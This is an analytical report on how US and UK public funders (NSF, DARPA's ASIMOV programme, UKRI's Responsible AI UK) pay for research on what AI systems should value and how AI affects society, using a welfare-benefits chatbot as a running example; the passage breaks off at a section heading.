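# Government research funding for normative and societal questions about AI

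## What the questions are and why a government might pay

Governments fund much university research, and some of that money now goes to questions about artificial intelligence (AI) that engineering cannot settle, namely what AI systems ought to value and how AI affects the societies that adopt it. The main public funders are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies in the United States, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the European Union, and the national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. These funders also pay for work on making AI systems secure and AI products trustworthy, and they often report all of this spending as one sum, so a published total rarely shows how much went to questions of value.

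### Four kinds of research

A normative question asks what an AI system ought to value, whom it should serve, or how it should settle conflicts between people's values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separated this from the technical task of getting a system to act reliably on whatever values its builders choose. He argued that more data about people will not answer a normative question, because what people do and believe can be mistaken. A builder who trains a system on examples of good conduct still has to decide whose conduct is good. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the epistemic problem of finding out what people want from the normative problem of deciding whether those wants should be the target of alignment. This distinction helps in reading lists of grants, since a survey of a thousand citizens mostly addresses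 the epistemic problem.

Societal questions are about how AI affects work, politics, relationships, institutions and the distribution of power. Researchers answer them with trials, interviews and statistics.

Technical safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, whatever the intention is. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) and more than 100 contributors set out an agenda for this work that excludes policy research. They note that much current research uses "alignment" to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They do address values at one point, where they ask researchers to check whether a system's specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. They add that voting and similar procedures can manage disagreement over how AI should behave, but that no method can remove it.

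Funders use the term "responsible AI" for work on fairness, accountability, assurance and trust in deployed systems. UKRI's AI strategy, published in February 2026, lists assurance, safety, explainability and bias mitigation under this heading, along with "social measures for effective and responsible deployment". A study of whom a system should serve could fit under the social measures, but the wording does not call for one.

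Some researchers think the line between technical and normative work is too crude. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that it treats several problems as one and hides the institutions that decide which people count and how people can later contest a system. Gabriel himself denied that the technical and normative parts are independent. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, fits moral theories about maximising good outcomes more easily than theories about rights, so an engineer's choice of method can narrow the choice of values. These are good reasons not to classify whole projects as technical or normative, since one grant can pay for several kinds of work, but a funder can still ask which questions a grant pays someone to answer.

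### The example of a benefits chatbot

A chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits raises all four kinds of question, and governments have begun to run such chatbots. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about tax, benefits and visas from official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The latest version runs on Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic.

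Whose interests should the chatbot put first? The claimant wants all the money the rules allow, the department wants to protect its budget, and the company that trained the model wants to sell its product. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship between the AI agent, its user, its developer and society, and counts it as a failure when a system unduly favours one of them at another's expense. The stakes for claimants are large. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* cites an estimate that about £24 billion of benefits and other support goes unclaimed in Britain each year, and quotes Amnesty International UK's concern about answers that might dissuade people from applying. Someone has to decide whether the chatbot should tell claimants who ask about one benefit that they seem to qualify for another, and whether it is worse to encourage a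 hopeless claim or discourage a good one. The service's headline accuracy score of 90% does not distinguish between these two mistakes.

One possible answer comes from the law of trustees and agents. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer owes users a duty of loyalty when it has discretionary control over interests central to their welfare, they cannot protect themselves, and they come to rely on it over long use. By this test, the developer of a benefits chatbot may owe the duty to a claimant who returns for months but not to someone who asks a single question. Lange also argues that whoever has control owes the duty, so a department that sets the chatbot's scope would share it with the company that trains its model. Working out what such a theory requires of a welfare office is ordinary normative research that a government could fund.

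The societal question is what the chatbot does to claimants, caseworkers and appeals. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 hard questions on food stamps. Those working alone got 49% right. Those who also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest unaided. Caseworkers also ignored much of the correct advice, and got only 65% of the hardest questions right when every suggestion was correct.

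*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from Colorado, from a test of a system that drafts follow-up questions for officials deciding unemployment claims. The officials liked the system, and its questions were better than those in the historical record. But it did not improve the quality or speed of their work compared with a control group handling the same past cases without it. Both trials measured the quality of answers or questions and the time that staff took. Neither could show what happens to appeals in a live service, where a chatbot might discourage someone from pursuing a claim and so leave them with no decision to appeal.

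Technical safety research tests whether the chatbot follows its instructions. GOV.UK Chat's designers told it to stay within published guidance, and the Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts in the pilots to trick it into inappropriate answers. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked against those attempts, but not that the instructions are fair to claimants.

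Certification falls under responsible AI. An agency that wants to buy or run the chatbot needs someone to vouch for its accuracy, fairness and record-keeping. The Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) acknowledges that the panel cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. Research on audit methods could help provide that assurance. An auditor would still need a standard to audit against, and part of that standard is whom the chatbot should serve.

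### The economic case for public money

The argument for funding this research from taxes is the same one economists make for basic science. Suppose a team works out a well-defended rule for when an agency's advice chatbot should put a claimant's interests ahead of the agency's. One organisation can use the rule without using it up, and once the team has published its reasoning, anyone can apply the rule without permission. Economists call a good with these two properties a public good. The team cannot charge for the rule, and keeping it secret would not help much, because a rule about whose interests come first needs public acceptance to work.

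Suppose the study costs £500,000 and is worth £100,000 to each of twenty organisations that run advice chatbots. Its total value is £2 million, four times its cost, but no single organisation gains enough to pay for it, and each would rather wait for another to do so. A funding gap exists whenever a study costs more than any one organisation would gain from it but less than the total gain to all of them.

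Writers on AI have used the argument for a decade. AI Impacts (2016) treated the development of "friendly AI" as a global public good, while noting that its components may belong to different categories of such goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to assess how far the framework fits advanced AI. UKRI gives a version of the same argument when it says its role includes "addressing specific market failures". The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimates that each pound of public research spending brings £8 of net benefit in the long run. That is an average over all research and development, not an estimate of the return on AI ethics research.

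Anyone can use a finding about values, as with a textbook public good, but people who reject those values may count its use as a loss. Gabriel responded by looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than for the true morality. If he is right, a process that people accept is as much a public good as any particular conclusion, and a government has a better claim than a company to pay for that process.

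Companies may also have reasons to avoid certain answers. Lange points out that a commercial assistant can have a conflict of loyalty when its developer tunes it to keep users engaged. A study confirming such a conflict could cost the developer money. Three economists also modelled firms racing to develop advanced AI and found that rivalry may push them towards speed, as UChicago News reported in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A government has interests of its own too, especially when it pays the benefits that its chatbot explains. This is one argument for ring-fencing the research money, so that officials may spend it only on a stated purpose.

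However, firms do pay for normative research when it also helps their products or reputation. Gabriel wrote his paper while employed by the AI company DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues describe an emerging best practice for developers to publish "specifications" or "constitutions" that set out how their models should behave, and somebody at each company has to think about what goes into them. They also identify "areas of mutual interest", such as shared filters for dangerous training data, where rivals lose little by cooperating. In the invented example, a company that expected the study to save it £600,000 in complaints and bad press would commission it without a grant. A grant for the same study would then have no additionality, which means that the research would not have happened without the grant. Whether real grants have additionality is an empirical question.

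Reviews of the research literature suggest that private interest has left normative and societal questions about AI understudied. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that the field concentrated on technical work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that questions about "whose values" are "hardly addressed", even though the major firms have alignment teams. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers often leave their normative concepts unspecified and seldom use theory to justify their design choices. Underinvestment would produce this pattern, but the reviews are weak evidence of a funding gap because they count papers rather than money, and a shortage of interested philosophers would produce much the same pattern.

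### From a budget to a grant

Public money reaches researchers in stages. A legislature approves a budget, an agency divides its share among programmes, and a programme publishes a call for applications (American agencies say "solicitation"). Reviewers rank the applications, the agency makes awards, and the recipients report on their work. A normative question can be left out at any of these stages without anyone deciding to exclude it.

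Research on these questions is safest when it is named in law. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US Congress told an NSF directorate to attend to the ethical and societal side of new technologies, and NSF cites that instruction as the basis for a programme called ReDDDoT (Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies). British budgets start from broader purposes. The 2025 Spending Review promised £86 billion for research and development over four years. DSIT received £58.5 billion of it and passed £38.6 billion to UKRI, which divided the money among curiosity-driven research, government priorities, innovative companies and shared infrastructure. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* shows £1,584 million aimed at AI, all of it under government priorities and innovative companies. UKRI wants its investments to attract an average of at least £3 of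 private money for every £1 of public money. Because the target is an average, some projects can attract none, but a programme manager who funds a study of fairness to claimants has to find the private money elsewhere.

Researchers can also propose their own questions under the curiosity-driven heading. Over the four years, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, where philosophers would normally apply, has £167 million for applicant-led work across all its subjects. The Economic and Social Research Council has £281 million, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council has £1,170 million. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Policy update* (2026) warns that curiosity-driven funding as a whole stays flat in cash and so falls in real terms. The applicant-led part, however, grows from £815 million to £866 million a year, which roughly matches inflation of 2%.

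If a funding call asks for validated tools in regulated sectors, a philosopher can join only as a partner in someone else's engineering project. Interdisciplinary projects are also at risk. UKRI is ending a pilot scheme that took applications across its research councils, though it plans to use the same method in its ordinary grant programmes. A review panel made up mostly of computer scientists may struggle to score a moral argument alongside a prototype that has test results. After an award, the ethics strand of a large project is easy to cut back when the engineering runs late.

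Reporting can make the loss hard to see. NSF announced more than $18 million for 44 teams in the first round of ReDDDoT under a headline about ethical and societal considerations. The projects include a Georgetown University study of how to measure the effects of AI tools in government agencies, which is close to the benefits example, but also work on phosphorus pollution and human waste. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which UKRI funds, says in its *RAi Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) that over £17 million of its projects are speeding up the adoption of responsible AI practices and technologies. Neither total shows how much money went to answering normative questions.

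Funders have five main ways of paying, and each puts the choice of question in different hands.

- Single grants pay one team for one project, and the team usually frames the question; the larger ReDDDoT awards run to $1.5 million over three years.
- Centres receive money for several years and set much of their own agenda, like the AI research laboratories described in SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*.
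- Regranting hands a large sum to one body, which then runs its own competitions: UKRI put £31 million into RAi UK on these terms, as King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* explains.
- Topics written by officials fix the question in the call itself, and applicants compete to answer it.
- Co-funding brings in companies or foundations to share the cost, as the Ford Foundation and two other philanthropic partners did for ReDDDoT.

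## How United States agencies award the money

NSF makes grants for work that researchers propose, and it runs the main American programmes on responsible AI and on societal questions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsors high-risk research for the US military, chooses the research questions itself and signs contracts with organisations that offer to answer them.

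### How NSF chooses between proposals

NSF has eight directorates, most of which cover a group of disciplines. The two most relevant to this research are the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) and the Directorate for Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE). SBE faces closure, although NSF still listed it on its website in August 2026.

One or more NSF directorates publish a solicitation, which sets the topic, the total budget, the expected number of awards and the rules on who may apply. A programme officer, the NSF employee in charge of the competition, sends each proposal to outside experts, who judge its potential to advance knowledge ("intellectual merit") and to benefit society ("broader impacts"). The reviewers only advise. The programme officer recommends which proposals to fund, considering the budget and the balance among the selected projects.

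Neither NSF criterion rules out a normative question. A good argument about whom an AI system should serve advances knowledge and could benefit many people, even if computer scientists find it hard to score. The broader impacts criterion is about society, but it doesn't necessarily favor such work, because every applicant has to meet it. A team building a faster scheduling program for hospitals can meet it by describing shorter waiting times, without studying whether patients would agree about who should be seen first.

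According to Granted AI, a commercial grants service, NSF has cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two and now lets its own staff write one of them. It has also made panel meetings optional and given programme officers more discretion over which proposals to fund. The company says NSF made these changes because of staff cuts and a backlog of proposals. If this account is right, the changes could hurt normative research. Without a panel meeting, a philosopher loses the chance to explain to computer scientists why an argument counts as a result, and one reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal can block its funding. The changes could also help, because a sympathetic officer can now back an unusual project more easily.

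### Between computing and social science

Suppose a philosopher wants three years of funding to work out whose interests a benefits chatbot should put first. Her question is about AI, so she might start with CISE, the National Science Foundation's computing directorate.

NSF defined AI research broadly in *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a solicitation for large university centres at $16 million to $20 million each. The definition includes AI safety and "the role of ethics in the design and perception of increasingly sophisticated machine intelligence". But every institute also had to make ambitious advances in foundational AI, meaning theory and methods that do not depend on any one application. NSF warned that a proposal without a clear plan for such advances was unlikely to qualify. The philosopher's result would be a reason to design the chatbot one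 way rather than another, but it would not make any algorithm work better, so at most she could join the engineers' proposal as a partner.

SBE, the home of economists, sociologists and psychologists, looks more promising, but the Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2) programme it leads is about how scientists conduct their own research. The programme's latest solicitation, *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)*, lists seven sample questions, on matters such as mentoring students and working with local communities. Only one mentions AI, and it concerns how AI changes research practice, for example who counts as the author of a paper. Her question of whether a welfare department's chatbot should favour claimants does not fit ER2 well. A survey of what claimants want from the chatbot would suit SBE's disciplines better, but it would not answer her question.

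NSF has tried to bridge the gap with programmes shared by several directorates. All eight directorates sponsored the latest ER2 solicitation. ReDDDoT, a responsible technology programme NSF set up with philanthropic partners, had programme officers from six. Shared programmes widen the range of people who read a proposal. They may also be easier to drop than a directorate's core competitions, because no discipline depends on them. NSF has since archived the ER2 and ReDDDoT solicitations.

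### ReDDDoT

NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* aimed to build ethical, legal and societal considerations, and community values, into technology from the start. NSF focused the first round on AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention. Five philanthropic funders were partners, but most of the money was public, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Can Philanthropy and Government Work Together to Drive Socially Responsible Tech?*

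The 44 awards that NSF announced in September 2024 comprised 21 planning grants of up to $300,000, nine workshop grants of up to $75,000 and 14 larger awards. NSF gives each university in a joint project its own award, so the 44 awards cover only 37 projects, and the 14 larger awards cover eight. Four of the larger awards went to a single project on privacy in AI training data, shared by Columbia, Georgetown, the University of Maryland and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center. If the $1.5 million ceiling had applied to each larger award, the round could have cost about $28 million. If the ceilings applied to each project instead, the maximum would be a little under $19 million, much closer to the announced total of over $18 million.

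Twenty of the 37 projects name AI in their titles. The others include a flood-planning tool at Louisiana State University and a study of rural electricity networks at Iowa State. The AI projects mostly build or improve something:

- The Mozilla Foundation and Indiana University are creating language datasets with the communities that speak the languages. Indiana University's *Dr. Francis Tyers has received a grant from NSF agency* (2024) describes the method as one that also builds those communities' own capacity.
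- The University of California, Santa Cruz, is working with people who stutter on speech recognition that serves them better.
- Data & Society, a research institute, is developing ways for the public to take part in assessing AI's environmental effects, which is close to a societal question.

None of the 37 titles is plainly about a normative question. Titles are a poor guide to what a team argues, and the privacy team has to consider who should control personal data. Still, an applicant proposing mainly to produce an argument would have been unusual on this list.

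NSF said in 2024 that it expected to hold a second round, and it opened one on 18 April 2025. The call offered $12 million for about 31 awards, according to *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, a listing by the federal funding tracker HigherGov. A University of Utah notice to researchers, *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)*, confirms that the deadline was 8 July. It is unclear whether NSF made any awards from this round.

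NSF changed the goals between the two calls. In 2024 the first goal included "filling gaps in research, innovation, and capacity building". In 2025 it was instead to accelerate "use-inspired and translational research", meaning research aimed at practical use. A goal of empowering communities, including "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", became one of empowering "all Americans". Ethical and societal considerations stayed in the text. But an applicant who could show that nobody had studied a question had a better case under the 2024 wording, and the funding gap described earlier is that kind of gap.

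### Research ethics and graduate training

ER2 is a smaller programme. In its latest solicitation, NSF planned to spend $5.4 million a year on 10 to 15 awards across all the sciences it funds. An ordinary research project could receive up to $400,000 over three years, and a partnership between organisations up to $700,000 over four. NSF expected the leaders of each team to know both the relevant scientific field and "ethics, values, evaluation, or pedagogy". A philosopher with no scientific training would therefore need a scientist to co-lead the project.

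NSF ties its ER2 programme to a federal law in which Congress requires universities to train NSF-funded students and researchers in the responsible conduct of research. ER2 builds the knowledge behind that training. Research ethics therefore has a legal basis, but no similar law requires anyone to study what AI systems should value.

NSF also pays to train graduate students. The University of Texas at Austin runs a traineeship called Convergent, Responsible, and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Training Experience, which had 14 trainees when NSF profiled it in *Advancing Ethical Artificial Intelligence Through the Power of Convergent Research*. Two professors mentor each trainee, and the trainees choose their own research questions. One trainee, an urban planner, compares cities designed by an AI image generator with those designed by people. Others work on smart hand tools that make industrial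 jobs safer, or study what it would take for a humanoid robot to respect human autonomy.

The robot project comes closest to a normative question, because the trainee has to say what respecting autonomy means. Most of the other projects apply values that the programme has already chosen. It defines ethical AI by fairness, privacy, safety and inclusivity, which are reasonable values but can conflict. For example, a benefits chatbot that asks claimants about disability can serve disabled people better but gives them less privacy. Deciding which value should take priority requires normative research, not just a list of values. The programme's director, Junfeng Jiao, hopes the programme will help agencies such as NSF define how AI should be used ethically, which would require addressing these conflicts.

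The same NSF traineeship scheme funds a project at Stony Brook University on bias in data, people and institutions. Some of its trainees are working with the Innocence Network, a coalition of groups that help wrongly convicted people, to develop an AI tool that finds prisoners whose convictions a court might overturn. The team tries to remove bias from old case records, which is a responsible AI problem, and the research also addresses the societal question of how institutions treat people.

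The profile does not give the size of the Texas award. NSF's *Newest NRT awardees empower STEM graduate students through mentorship* describes another round of the scheme, in which 25 awards totaled $75 million, an average of $3 million each. Traineeships can matter beyond the research they produce, because universities need people who understand both computing and ethics before they can propose joint projects. Texas has also made its course sequence on AI and society a permanent option for graduate students across the university.

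### TRAILS

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, is the largest of these investments. It opened in May 2023 with $20 million from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

TRAILS also regrants some of its funding. *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI* announced five TRAILS grants totalling $515,000 and averaging $103,000, with four George Washington University professors among the recipients. The grants fund research on how institutions use AI and how trust in it builds over time, including projects to measure that trust. These questions are mainly societal, and the findings could contribute to responsible AI.

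Research on trust can measure whether people trust a system without asking whether they should. Claimants may come to trust a chatbot that quietly protects the department's budget, and a careful study of their trust would count that as a success. To say that they should not trust it, a researcher needs a view of whom the chatbot should serve. TRAILS has "trustworthy" in its full name, which suggests an interest in whether systems deserve trust, so it is one of the few places where NSF money could support that work at scale.

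NSF's more recent institutes have different subjects. In its 2023 solicitation, NSF offered $100 million for institutes on astronomy, materials research and "strengthening AI". When it later announced $100 million in awards, it presented them as a way to secure American leadership in AI. The institutes it named work on new materials and on making molecules. Officials choose the themes before anyone applies, so a philosopher can propose another institute like TRAILS only if NSF has already decided to fund one.

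### What researchers could still apply for in late 2026

Most of these routes have closed. The deadline for ReDDDoT's second round passed in July 2025, and NSF has archived the program's 2024 page without naming a successor. NSF planned to hold an ER2 competition every January, but it has archived that solicitation too. In August 2026, it still described the archived solicitation as the latest version. The deadlines in the 2023 institutes call passed in 2024. The Texas traineeship is for graduate students, and the TRAILS grants described above went to researchers within a network of universities.

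NSF's general *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (CISE) solicitation for "future computing research" was still active in May 2026, with a target date every September. A computer scientist who wants to test whether chatbots treat claimants fairly can easily apply there, but a philosopher would have to present her question as a contribution to computing.

### Three awards sorted by kind

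NSF publishes an abstract for each award, which is more informative than the programme title. Three awards that began in September 2025 have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their titles, and each has an ethical or social purpose.

New York University received $399,999 from ER2, one dollar below the ceiling, for "Transforming Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research through Engineering Education". According to NSF's abstract, the team will write courses on responsible AI and robotics, train teachers to use them, and measure how they affect students' learning and the culture of research. The project is responsible AI work, and its measurement is social science, but it studies engineering education rather than AI's effects on society. The team wants engineers to see responsibility as central to their role. The abstract does not mention the normative question of whom engineers are responsible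 to when an employer and the public want different things, though the project could address it.

Clemson University received $211,976, also from ER2. NSF's *Collaborative Research* abstract describes a web tool that detects risks in education datasets so that people can make informed decisions about sharing them. This is also responsible AI work. The tool's users must still answer the normative question of whether a school should share pupils' records for research when the benefits go to other children.

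Gallaudet University, which serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students, received about $4.5 million for a traineeship on accessible AI. The university plans research with the Rochester Institute of Technology and closer ties with industry, according to NSF's *NRT-IPP* abstract. The work is mostly responsible AI, with some product development. The project is based on the view that AI should serve people whom designers often overlook. Few would dispute that view, and trainees are to apply it rather than examine how far the duty to serve these people extends or who should pay.

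Three awards cannot represent all of NSF's grants, and a different selection could include more normative work. A programme that NSF runs jointly with Amazon, for example, funded a Harvard project called "A Normative Economic Approach to Fairness in AI", according to NSF's list of awards. Normative work can win NSF money, at least when it is framed in terms of economics or computing. But because the ER2 programme has "ethical" in its name, someone adding up its grants would count both ER2 awards as AI ethics, although neither team has promised to answer a question about what AI should value.

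### Why the totals cannot simply be divided

NSF says it invests over $700 million a year in AI.

| Programme | Total | Approximate yearly amount | What else the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDDDoT, first round | $18 million | $6 million over three years | Floods, electricity networks, water treatment |
| ER2 | $5.4 million a year | $5.4 million | Research conduct in all the sciences |
| TRAILS | $20 million | $4 million over five years | Measuring trust in AI |
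| Texas traineeship | $3 million, if it received the scheme's average | $0.6 million over five years | Training in robotics and urban design |

The yearly amounts add up to about $16 million, or a little over 2% of $700 million. That percentage would be a poor estimate of the share that goes to normative and societal questions.

The $16 million includes projects unrelated to AI, and most of the AI projects build tools or train people. It also includes money from outside NSF, since philanthropic funders contributed to ReDDDoT and NIST contributed to TRAILS. But it leaves out normative and societal research in NSF's other programmes, such as the Harvard project or an ethicist's share of an engineering grant. The published totals don't show whether the figure is too high or too low overall.

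Annual totals also depend on when the money is counted. NSF committed all of New York University's three-year grant at the start, so a count of new commitments would put the full amount in one year, while the table spreads such money over several years. Counted as commitments, the first ReDDDoT round would add $18 million in 2024 and nothing afterwards. Even a single award can have two totals, as Gallaudet's does, with an estimated total of $4,498,537 and commitments of $4,773,287.

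The $700 million is also hard to interpret because NSF's AI spending includes institutes that use AI to study materials and stars, and few people would expect a telescope project to spend part of its budget on ethics. To calculate a useful percentage, someone would have to read the abstracts, sort the grants by kind of research, and divide those that fund more than one kind. NSF could reduce this work by asking applicants to state how much of their budget goes to each kind.

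### ASIMOV and the ethics of autonomous weapons

DARPA has funded a more direct attempt to assess how machines handle ethical situations. Its Strategic Technology Office published the call for the Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme in January 2024. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. ASIMOV is meant to produce benchmarks rather than autonomous systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*.

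According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, the contractors have to build software that generates many versions of a scenario at increasing levels of ethical difficulty. Suppose a drone has orders to destroy a truck carrying ammunition. In an easy version, the truck is alone on a desert road. In harder versions, it passes a market, the driver may be a medic, or waiting for a clear shot would expose friendly soldiers to attack. If the method works, officials who test weapons will have a common scale for the difficulty of the cases a system can handle. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the scale with the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate a technology's maturity.

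The DARPA work is mainly technical safety research, since someone else has already set the standards, but building the scale of difficulty requires some normative work. To decide whether the market or the exposed soldiers make the harder case, a contractor needs a view on how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians. Moral theories disagree about that, and DARPA seems to have allowed for the disagreement by funding several approaches at once. ExecutiveGov (2024) reports that the contractors are studying different theoretical frameworks, as well as safety, assurance and whether ethics can be quantified.

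The programme takes its values from the armed forces. DARPA (2024) says the work tests whether autonomous weapons can follow "human ethical norms", but the stated aim is to measure them "within the context of military operational values". Keller lists the US military's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A weapon could satisfy all five and still favour its own side's soldiers over foreign civilians more than those civilians would accept. The programme measures how well autonomous weapons perform, so it does not address whether the military should use them at all.

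Starting from military values is defensible. The armed forces answer to an elected government and must obey the laws of war, and a testing office needs a standard it can apply before philosophers agree on one. An advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications also works with the contractors throughout. DARPA's promise to measure ethics "objectively and quantitatively" is dangerous, though. A test can objectively measure whether a drone meets a chosen standard, but choosing the standard is a moral judgement, and a precise score could make officials forget that.

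The choice of contractors raises a similar concern. DARPA awarded seven contracts in December 2024, six of them to companies: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab and Systems & Technology Research. Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab make weapons, so they are helping to design tests that their own products may one day have to pass, though they also know better than most philosophers how such systems fail. The seventh contract went to the University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University. In *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025), Arizona State's academics describe the project as research in military ethics. ASIMOV's two phases last 24 months, so the work would finish around the end of 2026 if it began when DARPA announced the contracts. Military testers will then have to decide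 whether to adopt any of the benchmarks, and whose scale of difficulty to use.

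## How UK Research and Innovation funds through consortia

In 2023, UKRI gave £31 million to RAi UK, a consortium of academics led by the University of Southampton, and it later added £4 million. UKRI let the consortium decide which questions about responsible AI mattered and who should answer them, whereas DARPA's officials decide what ASIMOV's contractors will measure. Other British public funding for AI safety includes grants from the AI Security Institute and from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's Safeguarded AI programme.

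### How the consortium chose its themes

RAi UK held its largest competition, for "keystone" projects, in the winter of 2023–24. According to UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, the consortium first ran roundtables at town-hall events in London, Cardiff, Belfast and Glasgow, consulted people who work on AI, and took advice from its strategy group. It then chose three themes: how organisations and economies adapt to AI, how to limit AI's harms while getting its benefits, and how Britain should approach AI law and regulation in an international context.

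These themes are mostly societal, but values come up in all of them. On harms, for example, RAi UK acknowledged that AI involves trade-offs over privacy, labour rights and social justice, and that the damage can outweigh the benefit. It then turned to the need for validation and auditing, so that decision makers understand the limits of their systems, rather than to the philosophical question of how to weigh the damage against the benefit. An audit of a benefits chatbot could show that it saves the department money and misleads one claimant in fifty, but someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

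Philosophy and applied ethics were eligible subjects, but RAi UK would not fund a project without a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines, and it expected bids of £2 million to £3.5 million. A philosopher studying whose interests the chatbot should put first therefore had to find computer scientists and partners outside universities, and to plan a project large enough to need at least £2 million. RAi UK planned to tell teams by 5 January 2024 whether they could submit a full application, which was due six weeks later, on 16 February. Each university could submit only one full application.

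A panel of RAi UK's leaders and outside experts screened the first bids. Other experts reviewed the full applications, and a final panel of RAi UK members, outsiders and UKRI representatives chose the projects, aiming for at least one on each theme. RAi UK's own investigators could not lead a project, but they could be co-leads or advisers. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who know the subject well enough to judge it often want to work on it too. It is still a drawback of regranting, since people who know a consortium's members may find it easier than strangers to guess what the panel wants.

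The winners had to keep each year's spending within 5% of their plan and could not extend the grant. They also had to reserve a fifth of their money and research time for joint activities to be decided later. Rules like these are awkward for a researcher whose argument might fail in the second year and need rethinking, though they are manageable for a project made up of workshops and software releases.

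### What the £12 million paid for

Three keystone projects shared £10.5 million, in roughly equal parts, as UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* sets out:

- PROBabLE Futures, which Northumbria University leads, studies how police, courts and probation services use AI systems whose outputs are only probably right.
- AdSoLve, at Queen Mary University of London, tests the limitations of large language models in medicine and law.
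- Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), at the University of Glasgow, builds tools that let people without a technical background audit AI systems.

UKRI said the awards covered health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. But finance does not appear in its descriptions of the three projects, and RAi UK later left it out of its list of the sectors they cover. A further £650,000 went to the Productivity Institute to study what would encourage firms to adopt responsible AI, and £750,000 to a project on public voices.

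PROBabLE Futures studies how uncertainty gets lost as evidence from AI tools passes from police to prosecutors to the courts, a problem that no single police force has much reason to study. For example, facial recognition software might give a 70% chance that a man in a video is a known burglar. An officer writes "identified from CCTV" in the file, a prosecutor reads the file, and by the time of the trial nobody remembers the 70%. The researchers have produced a checklist for police forces and a collection of mock-trial studies. The work is partly societal research and partly responsible AI research. It also raises the normative question of how many false suspicions are worth one extra conviction, though the project's stated aim is to support the existing values of the justice system.

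PHAWM comes closer to asking people what those values should be. Its researchers ran workshops with 17 people on health systems and with 96 cultural heritage professionals, and asked the health group how to define and measure harm. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", so that an audit would record good outcomes as well as bad ones. If patients and teachers define the harms that an audit looks for, they have some say in what counts as a good system. They may also disagree with one another, which a workbench can record but can't resolve.

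Some of the evidence for results is thin. In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) says that AdSoLve's toolkit cut "identified demographic bias" by 15% in trials at three NHS trusts and raised clinicians' confidence in AI-generated insights by 20%. It does not give the starting levels or explain how bias and confidence were measured. More confidence is good only if the insights are correct, and the trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles showed how much damage a trusted but mistaken suggestion can do.

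By August 2025 the whole programme had recorded 157 publications, 103 collaborations and 36 influences on policy. Grant holders reported these results themselves, through a system called Researchfish. The report that gives these totals puts follow-on funding at £1.9 million in one place and at least £3 million in another. In most of the policy work it describes, researchers supplied evidence, for example to a parliamentary inquiry on human rights and AI. It is harder to find a law or rule that changed as a result. Karen Yeung's project at the University of Birmingham got further. Her team helped equality bodies take part in writing European technical standards for AI, and secured draft provisions on fundamental rights. The project's effect depends on whether those provisions remain in the published standards.

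RAi UK has also paid for work that a company might have funded. It awarded three enterprise fellowships to academics who wanted to turn their research into businesses, and judged applicants partly on "commercial credibility". One fellow is developing software that detects damaged fruit in banana processing. Banana producers would benefit directly from wasting less fruit, so the case for a grant has to rest on the high risk of early research rather than on the software being a public good.

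### The public-voice project

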